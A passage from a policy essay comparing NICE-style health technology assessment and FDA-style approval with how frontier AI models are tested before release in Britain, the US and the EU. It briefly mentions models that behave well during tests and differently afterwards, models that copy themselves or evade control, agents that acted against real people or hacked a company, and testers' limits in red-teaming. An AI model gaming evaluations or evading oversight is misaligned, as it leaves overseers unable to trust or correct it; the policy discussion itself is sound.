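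| Moderate, after some development | Tie guidance to a version, configuration and scope of use, with review triggers; require evidence that results will carry over to the NHS, and a plan to collect UK data; make more use of conditional recommendations; add a short frontier AI checklist |
| Lower, in the longer term | Require an exact specification of the system; require plans for controlling change; count the real costs of buying, connecting and maintaining the system; build up NICE's own expertise |

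The recommendations in the high tier mostly tighten what NICE already does. The conditional recommendations in the middle tier resemble managed access, with monitoring and explicit criteria for stopping.

The two recommendations that deal most directly with hidden change, exact specification and change plans, are both in the lowest tier. This is the study's most important finding for anyone who wants to use HTA as a template. The study lists exact specification first because an appraisal has to start from a description of what is being appraised, but rates it among the hardest to achieve.

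It also casts doubt on the middle tier. NICE cannot tie its guidance to a configuration that nobody has described, and a change cannot trigger a review if nobody reports it. Tying guidance to a version may therefore be less feasible than Hill and colleagues suggest, at least until vendors provide proper specifications. In the meantime, NICE could tie its guidance to the intended use and the level of human approval, which are easier to describe and check, but this would miss many of the changes that make evidence out of date.

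According to the study, the harder recommendations would need new kinds of evidence, agreed ways of recording changes, closer links with developers and hospitals, and more active oversight after a recommendation. Some of that oversight may lie outside NICE's remit. Meeting these needs is harder because the company that sells a copilot may rent the underlying model from another company, and it can pass on only what that company chooses to tell it.

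NICE would face these problems in unusually favourable conditions, because the product has a medical purpose, its users are trained professionals, and the NHS is a known buyer that could contractually require a log of changes to the product and stop paying if it did not get one. A body that appraised frontier models before release would have none of these advantages, and it would also have to consider harms outside healthcare.

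The appraisal body's task would be easier in one respect, because the developer of a frontier model controls the model and can hand over an exact copy for testing. The body would then know which version it had examined. The difficulty would come later, when thousands of customers connected that model to their own data and software. The body's verdict would still be true of the model but might be of little use in judging the products built on it.

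### How a change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device after approval. In the FDA's approach, the plan also sets out how the manufacturer will test each change, what standard the changed device must still meet, and how the manufacturer will assess the effects on safety and performance. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review each time, but any change outside the plan still needs one.

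An invented plan for a copilot that drafts discharge summaries might look like this:

| Change | Test | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of the same model | Doctors check 1,000 drafts for missing medicines | Release if the drafts meet the agreed limit |
| Updated treatment guidelines | Doctors check 200 drafts affected by the update | Release if they find no serious error |
| A new summary template | Two wards try it for two weeks | Release if checking time does not rise |
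| Permission to change prescriptions | None in the plan | Full review before anyone uses it |

The agreed limit has to specify whether it applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the manufacturer promises that no more than 2% of drafts will leave out a medicine, and doctors find 12 such drafts among 1,000. The observed rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The new version passes if the limit applies to the observed rate and fails if it applies to the upper end of the interval, as in IQWiG's rules for German drugs. A manufacturer that could choose between the two after seeing the result would nearly always choose the observed rate.

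Such a plan handles routine updates well. Without one, a manufacturer may have to either seek approval for every improvement or leave an old version in use when a safer one is ready. Hill and colleagues want NICE to require such a plan or an HTA equivalent. NICE would need more from the plan than the regulator does, because an update can leave a device just as safe but change its value for money, as the 30 extra seconds of checking did.

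The plan works less well for unexpected uses, because nobody can write tests for them in advance. A new general-purpose model may be able to do things the old one could not, and staff may start using it for them. The manufacturer can block known uses outside the plan, but it also has to watch for new ones.

### The National Commission's proposals

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, seven months after the study. The MHRA had set it up a year earlier as an independent advisory body. Two NHS doctors led it: Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, and Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. Its 44 recommendations mainly concern the licensing regulator's role, while the Sheffield study was written for the HTA body.

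According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission similarly concluded that current rules suit static products that a regulator can assess at a single point in time. The rules make it hard to update AI models, which need regular updates to stay safe, so the Commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) record that the commissioners had heard an MHRA presentation on change control plans in March.

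Its most original proposal is staged authorisation, which the official announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars. Under this scheme:

1. The MHRA gives a promising new AI model a limited authorisation.
2. Hospitals that can show they are ready for it use it under close supervision, with extra controls on risk.
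3. The manufacturer and the hospitals collect evidence on how safe it is and how well it works.
4. The MHRA decides whether to grant a fuller authorisation.

Managed access concerns who pays for a product, whereas staged authorisation concerns whether hospitals may use it at all. A limited authorisation could be as hard to end as temporary funding, because a hospital may have reorganised its clinics around a copilot after using it for a year. An AI model with a limited authorisation would need a test as definite as the driving test, which learner drivers know in advance they must pass.

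The Commission also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. Manufacturers would report more regularly on performance, including any decline, and the public could look up safety information and adverse incidents for each device. The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, and manufacturers that broke the law could face fines. NICE can refuse to recommend a product or withdraw its guidance, but it cannot fine a manufacturer for hiding a change.

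Manufacturers and healthcare providers would share responsibility for controlling risks. Contracts would set out what each must do, and hospitals would assess their own readiness with a government toolkit. Sharing responsibility makes sense because hospitals can alter the AI systems they buy. But self-assessment is a weak check, particularly if hospitals that rate themselves as ready get early access to new tools.

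### Evidence, reactions and the government's response

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's open call for evidence drew 761 responses, that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and that 65% wanted more monitoring of products after launch. People who answer an open call are often those who already want change, so these percentages are a poor guide to opinion in general.

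The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. A regulator that followed their understandable preference for accuracy too literally would run into the problem described in the Sheffield study, because the most accurate tool can still be the one whose errors doctors miss.

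Most early reactions were favourable, which is unsurprising because many appeared in the government's own announcement. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential in his field, and particularly welcomed the support for monitoring. Haris Shuaib, who runs a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. His company would benefit from a monitoring requirement, but he is also one of the few people in the debate who monitor these systems every day.

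Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely on the scale now needed. A short-staffed hospital may buy a copilot to save time and then have nobody free to supervise it. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, similarly argued that hospitals must ask both whether a model is safe and whether particular staff are using it safely for a particular purpose.

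The Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the NHS, had asked the Commission for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research, as it explained in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). This matters for staged authorisation because a hospital that uses a partly tested tool to collect evidence is both treating patients and studying the tool, and research usually has stricter rules on approval and consent than ordinary care.

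The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, less than four weeks after they came out. According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the regulator will issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. But the government has promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation. A full timetable for the recommendations will follow by spring 2027.

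The MHRA is also starting the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers and hospitals on real products. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after launch, and the MHRA planned to select the first participants in November. The phase should provide some of the evidence that Hill and colleagues lacked for their review, including how often these products change and whether hospitals notice.

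Before any of this can apply to a product, the MHRA has to treat it as a medical device and put it in the right risk class. Many manufacturers of AI products currently classify their own products as Class I, the lowest-risk class, and the Commission found that this leaves regulators with only a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. The MHRA will consult on classification in 2027. HTN reported that, under recent MHRA guidance, products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review may not count as medical devices, which would put them outside the rules. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider for themselves what safe use requires.

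## Drug licensing as a model: the proposals for an FDA for AI

Health regulators can review an AI product only if it has a medical purpose, and most uses of a frontier model have none. People who want an agency to review such models before release have mostly modelled it on a licensing regulator, usually the FDA. Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and in 2019 three writers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for drug-style trials of algorithms. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the academic Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime and OpenAI's chief executive called for licences. Two critics of regulation, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, replied that licensing AI would lead to "technological stagnation".

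### Why a veto produces evidence

The FDA did not always have the power to block a drug before it went on sale. Under a 1906 law, the government could only inspect drugs already on the market and remove bad ones. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how, in 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked.

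Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Many rules include only one of these two steps. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, made AI developers report certain test results but did not require an official to approve those results before release.

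The veto changes what a company gains from testing. Suppose a company expects to earn £500 million from a drug and thinks the drug has a 60% chance of passing a trial that costs £50 million. If the company can sell the drug untested, the trial costs money and might produce unfavourable results. If it needs a successful trial to sell anything, running one is worth £250 million on average (60% of £500 million, minus the cost), and skipping it earns nothing.

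Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies repeatedly seek approval for new products. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so the same incentive should apply well to them.

Over time, the results build public knowledge. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute in the US, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now sees the same opportunity in AI, where developers have commercial reasons not to disclose how they build and test their models.

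### What the proposals would copy

The most detailed attempt to transfer the FDA's methods is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and based its proposal mainly on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices, including software. Under those rules, the FDA and the manufacturer agree in advance what a trial has to show. In the institute's invented example, a company tests software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. The trial includes 50 patients at each of 15 sites and aims for 98% accuracy. After approval, the FDA reviews a sample of patient data every six months.

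The institute would require a similar approval just before a developer makes a model widely available. Developers would tell the regulator about large training runs and document their data. They would then submit their own test results, outside audits and findings from small trials under realistic conditions, and they would have to prove that the model was safe. A company that wanted to use an approved model in, say, an energy system would need a second approval from the energy regulator, but the first would make it easier to get. Fees from developers would pay for much of this, as company fees do at the FDA, where they covered about half of its roughly $8 billion budget in 2023.

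The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that there is no agreed standard of evidence for showing that a model is safe. It would therefore start with light requirements and tighten them as the regulator learned. This is sensible, but in the early years the regulator could refuse a model without a settled standard for doing so, and the developer could fairly ask what result would have been good enough.

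*Certified Safe* takes more from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs, and borrows some principles from the FDA's clinical trials. Its process has five stages:

1. A developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations go further.
2. Before training, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do at several points along the way, and describes its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It may not start until the regulator has checked all this.
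3. During training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use and for monitoring it.

Salvador wants a gate before training because thieves can steal a model even if its developer never releases it. The scheme gives developers good reason to make accurate predictions, since a developer that predicts too little risks having its training paused and one that predicts too much has to pay for security it doesn't need.

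The computing threshold looks weaker. No model had reached it when Salvador wrote, although the largest have almost certainly passed it since. It also works only if dangerous models take a lot of computing to train. Salvador notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it only two years later.

The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It would borrow specific FDA functions and apply them mainly to finished products, because a tester can check whether a hiring tool works but cannot list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. It would require documentation for the underlying models, and it suggests looking to financial regulators, who are used to risks that spread through a whole system.

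The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that by the time a risk shows up in a product, it may already have spread to every other product built on the same model. Which of them is right depends on the harm. Bias in a hiring tool depends on the employer's data and on how managers use the scores, so a product review is the better way to look for it. The ability to help with a cyberattack is already in the model before anyone builds a product on it, and attackers will not apply for review. For the most severe dangers, then, an approval requirement has to apply to the model itself, where AI Now thinks FDA methods fit worst.

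### Can anyone define the product?

Carpenter and Ezell asked what conditions approval regulation needs in order to work, and whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They take no position on whether the FDA's system is the best one even for medicine.

Because a drug stays the same, a regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients to learn how often it damages the liver. But customers can make an AI model more dangerous by training it further on their own data or connecting it to tools, and a regulator may learn little about one version from an incident with another.

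An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), explains why neither a broad nor a narrow definition of a new product solves this. If every adapted model counts as new, the regulator will have too many to examine and will miss dangers for lack of time, but if only a few count, dangerous models will go unexamined. The draft also raises the possibility that models will produce new models, which would make the number to review grow even faster.

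A regulator could save time by quickly reviewing any model that closely resembles one it has already approved. The FDA does this for many medical devices, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the result "predicate creep". Each new device is similar to the last, but after several generations the newest may have little in common with the one the FDA originally examined. NICE gave the newer multiple sclerosis drugs an easier comparison in much the same way.

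Drug regulators also deal with a single company that sponsors each application and is responsible for it, and doctors control who gets the drug after approval. The company that deploys an AI model may not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly. No profession comparable to medicine supervises the model's use.

### Can experiments show the effects?

Carpenter and Ezell regard this as perhaps the most important obstacle. Drugs can go wrong in countless ways, but in practice regulators know where to look for most of them. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs.

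Large drug trials can involve up to 3,000 volunteers. If none of them suffers liver failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 among similar patients. If testers send 3,000 requests to an AI model and get no dangerous answer, the same limit applies, but only if real users' requests resemble the testers'. Attackers will deliberately look for requests that work. Even a rate of one in 1,000 could mean a million dangerous answers if people sent the model a billion such requests.

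The problem is worse when nobody can estimate the probabilities, and worse still when nobody has thought of the event. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, with regulators' stress tests of banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise check only for dangers they have imagined. Training may also teach a model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, a problem drug regulators do not have.

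A regulator with a veto needs tests that can justify a refusal. If it cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, it will have to approve nearly everything or refuse nearly everything. Developers will still have an incentive to produce evidence, but they will learn to produce whatever paperwork gets approval rather than evidence of whether their models are safe.

### Can companies avoid review?

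Even in medicine, companies do not always finish the studies they have promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA had lost most of its leverage because it had already let them sell the drugs.

A drug company would find it hard to sell a new medicine in secret, because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to list it. An AI developer has more ways to avoid review. It could train a model without reporting it, move the work to a country with weaker rules, or show the regulator one version and release another. Salvador adds that it could fake its test results or use an unapproved model inside the company. Internal use seems the most tempting of these, because a developer can use an unreleased model to write its software and speed up its research,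 whereas a drug company gains little from giving an unapproved drug to its own staff. An approval requirement that applies only to sales would not cover this use.

There are also reasons for optimism. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power may notice an unreported project, and the high cost keeps the number of developers small. Weaker rules abroad do not always drag standards down. Europe used to demand less evidence for drugs than the United States, but according to Carpenter and Ezell it moved towards the American standard.

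They stress that they have not shown that an FDA for AI is impossible. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect governments to learn how to test models and catch evasion through lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements. But they admit that learning gradually is dangerous if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe. The FDA gained its main powers after people had died, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that governments should not wait for similar harm from AI before acting. I find this the best argument for introducing pre-release approval early, even in an imperfect form, although it does not make the tests more reliable.

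### Testing whether the product works

Most proposals for reviewing AI models concentrate on danger. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should test efficacy alongside safety, because they cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits. The FDA makes this judgement for every new drug. It might accept severe nausea from a drug that extends the lives of cancer patients, but not from a headache tablet.

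Red-teaming cannot support such a judgement because it tests only for faults. AI Now wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and provide evidence that it helps, judged by its benefits to society and not just by profit or growth. It expects some products to fail. A system that works in a controlled test may not work in a real office, and for some uses of AI nobody yet has a sound way to measure the benefit.

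This would be hardest to apply to frontier models, whose makers seldom promise anything specific enough to test. One answer would be to pick a few important uses, such as programming or customer service, and measure how well the models perform in them. The models have improved so much since 2024 that few people would now deny they can do useful work. It is less clear how much each new release adds, and who benefits.

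In medicine, the patient usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse the drug. AI Now points out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on other people, who may not know about it. Suppose a hiring tool saves an employer 1,000 hours of work a year but wrongly rejects 50 good applicants. A regulator that tested efficacy by asking only the employer would conclude that the tool worked very well. It would have to count the benefits and harms to each group separately before weighing them against each other.

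### An HTA body as the alternative

A test of efficacy still leaves open the HTA question of whether a product does more good than the alternatives. An AI agency modelled on an HTA body would differ from an FDA for AI in several ways:

| | FDA-type body | HTA-type body |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the model safe and useful enough to release? | What does it add to what people already have, and at what cost or risk? |
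| If the evidence is weak | Refuse or delay | State how uncertain the finding is, and set a date for another look |
| If the developer ignores the verdict | It breaks the law | It can still release the model |
| Why a developer would cooperate | It cannot sell without approval | Buyers might act on the verdict |

HTA bodies also tend to explain their decisions more fully than the FDA does, though the difference is easily exaggerated. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the FDA publishes only a summary of its safety and efficacy evidence after an approval. According to the AI Now Institute, however, a 2007 law requires the FDA to share the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs, in which the agency sometimes challenges the company's conclusions. NICE goes further by also publishing the company's submission and the outside critique.

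An HTA-type body would cope better with the uncertainty that worries Carpenter and Ezell. It could report a hint of a serious danger, as IQWiG reports a hint of a benefit, without having to approve or reject the model. Developers would also have less reason to hide a model from an agency that could not block it. But without a veto, or a buyer like the NHS, they would also have less reason to show it the model, and the body would lose the incentive that makes approval regulation attractive.

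The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence after the FDA, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA should have examined more strictly. It finds few equivalents in AI, where smaller companies mostly depend on a handful of large suppliers and cannot easily refuse their products.

No one appears to have published a proposal for an HTA agency for frontier models themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions NICE in a footnote, crediting it with paying more attention than the FDA to whether people can access a treatment. Hill and colleagues consider only AI products for the health service.

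## How frontier models are examined before release now

Britain, the United States and the European Union all test frontier models or collect evidence about them, but none requires official approval before release. A company that launches a model in all three places may deal with British researchers, American security officials, the European Commission, California's emergency services office and any private testers it invites. AISI, which does much of the testing, has no legal power over developers, while the authorities with the clearest powers rely mainly on documents that developers write.

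### What Britain's testers do

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, which would pay NICE's large-company fee for about 350 drug appraisals, although the money also covers research and grants. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing power. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

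AISI tests models before and after launch. Its main research areas are:

| Area | What AISI wants to know |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can a model help with a cyberattack? |
| Safeguards | How well do its protections prevent misuse? |
| Alignment | How reliably does it behave as its developer intended? |
| Control | Can people still oversee it if it does not? |
| Autonomy | Can it do AI research, copy itself or evade control? |
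| Human influence | Could someone use it to change people's views or reduce their autonomy? |
| Societal resilience | How can society cope as AI spreads through critical sectors? |

These areas are a research programme, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not present them as tests that every model has to pass. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. That is a reasonable criterion, but AISI can apply it only to models that developers agree to show it.

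The result of a test also depends on how much the testers spend. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model breaks into a practice network on one attempt in 20, testers who pay for five attempts have a 23% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while testers who pay for 100 are almost certain to. A determined attacker may well pay for 100. An appraisal body would therefore have to fix the testing budget as well as the pass mark, because a model that passes a cheap test could fail a more expensive one.

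The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes technical papers, blog posts and a report on trends across the field. It also gives away much of its testing software. In one comparison, it found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

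That comparison would help an appraisal committee identify the comparator. If attackers will be able to download something equally capable within half a year, keeping a closed model off the market gives defenders about that much time. But AISI published it as research about the field. A NICE committee would also say whether a particular product was acceptable and why, whereas AISI leaves that judgement to the developer.

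### Access by goodwill

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They still consider it highly effective, and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for more power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it said it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to standards that the whole industry would develop. One practical argument for this approach is that researchers who depend on a company's cooperation may learn more from its engineers than inspectors would. AISI says its close work with developers gives it privileged access to their methods. But the arrangement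 depends on the continued support of the developers and their own government.

Some MPs doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter whether these commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

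The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out the British position on 30 November. He wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). For now, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

One advantage of a voluntary system is that releases can go ahead when testers have to pause their work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its evaluations. If the law had required the paused tests before every release, the pause would have held up every developer.

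### The American order

The American testing centre, CAISI, also works by agreement with developers. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By October 2026 AISI was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which gave security agencies a much larger part in the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the arrangement is meant to work:

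1. A small group of national security officials devises classified tests of advanced hacking ability and sets a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

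The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* stresses that developers share their models voluntarily. The 30-day period is far shorter than a NICE appraisal, which makes sense given how often developers release models, but it leaves little time to repeat a test or question a surprising result.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with biological weapons would not meet it, although CAISI could still examine the model under its own agreements.

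The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the role of the NSA director, who helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. No outsider can catch a mistake. Germany avoids this problem with drugs by having IQWiG assess the evidence and the G-BA decide. The Federation would similarly bring in federally funded research centres, whose staff already work on secret projects and take no money from AI developers, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. It also wants published criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently cannot find out how to qualify.

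### Tests that nobody outside can read

CAISI used to publish reports on the models it reviewed. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause the reports while the government implemented the order. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House's science adviser on 26 June (Budd, 2026). His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

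The new tests were ready by 1 August, as the order required. Two days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official had not immediately explained what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House then briefed the large developers. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part.

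The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued four federal bodies to enforce a freedom of information request for details of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

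The government soon released 132 pages, and Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an FDA-like regime in 2023, obtained a copy. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was therefore still secret three months after officials had finished it.

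Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, because they have seen the rules and most open-source developers have not. A large company can start preparing its next model for the tests, while a small one has to guess what they will involve. NICE, by contrast, shares even its draft scope with rival companies.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the government to defend itself. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported allegations that the framework could hide corruption and manipulation of AI. The allegations may be unfounded, but officials cannot easily show that they treated two companies alike if the rule they applied is secret.

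### Restrictions on particular models

The strongest American interventions of the summer did not depend on the tests. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes two cases of "improvised regulation" driven by fears about hacking, one involving Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Semafor reported that the administration had blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems and had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved.

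When NICE restricts a drug to a narrower group of patients, the company can read the committee's reasons and appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to argue from, and other developers could not tell what would lead to the same request being made of them. Politico, as quoted by Semafor, described the result as an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape".

Improvisation may have been the right choice. If officials learn that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, they cannot wait for a committee to consult on its methods. NICE has no emergency procedure for such cases because a delay in funding a drug rarely endangers the general public. An AI appraisal body would need one, with a time limit and a duty to publish its reasons afterwards, so that an emergency measure could not become permanent unnoticed.

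The episode also casts doubt on whether developers' cooperation is voluntary. A developer that may need the government's help with contracts, exports or security has good reason to agree to a request, even when the law doesn't require it. The US government therefore has more influence over releases than the order suggests, and much more than the UK government has.

### The dispute over British access

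Events in September showed that Britain's access to new frontier models depended on American consent. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, added that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

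The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the framework documents. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before their release, unless American testers had always gone first without anyone mentioning it.

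On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying their government (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the earlier report and this one. The reversal came too late for Britain to test the September models before release, because the public had already been using them for almost three weeks.

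The American position had some logic, since a government that suspects that a model is unusually good at hacking may want to find out before any foreign agency does, even a friendly one. It could also argue that two sets of testers would duplicate each other's work, although Europe's joint assessments of drugs show how to avoid duplication without excluding anyone.

In Europe, however, a regulation requires the agencies to cooperate, and a company cannot leave out one country because another government asked it to. Britain and the United States have only an understanding, and the reversal allows developers to share their models with AISI, but neither government requires them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that does not depend on seeing models early, such as helping British testing companies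 grow.

On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports could prompt a reassessment of a model, as review triggers do in HTA, if someone is responsible for acting on them.

### What developers must file in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would begin at ten times that number. Under the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

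A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that includes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, explaining why the model meets those criteria.

The code is closer to HTA in its provision for later review. The developer must update its report if new information undermines the case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. NICE has no comparable routine for most of the drugs it approves.

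The code normally requires outside experts to test a model as well. A developer can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer has looked for qualified testers and found none. The first exception saves work when little has changed, but it could lead to the "predicate creep" that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in medical devices, with small differences adding up until the newest model no longer resembles any that outsiders have tested.

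Developers send most of this information only to the AI Office. The code asks them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never read the argument for a model's safety.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. NICE and AISI have no comparable powers. But a developer needs no permission to launch, so the Commission is more likely to act on a model that people are already using. The experience with cancer drugs suggests that withdrawing such a model will be difficult.

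### What developers must publish in California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

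Large developers also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. This partly fills a gap in proposals for an FDA for AI, most of which would apply only when a developer wanted to sell or release a model.

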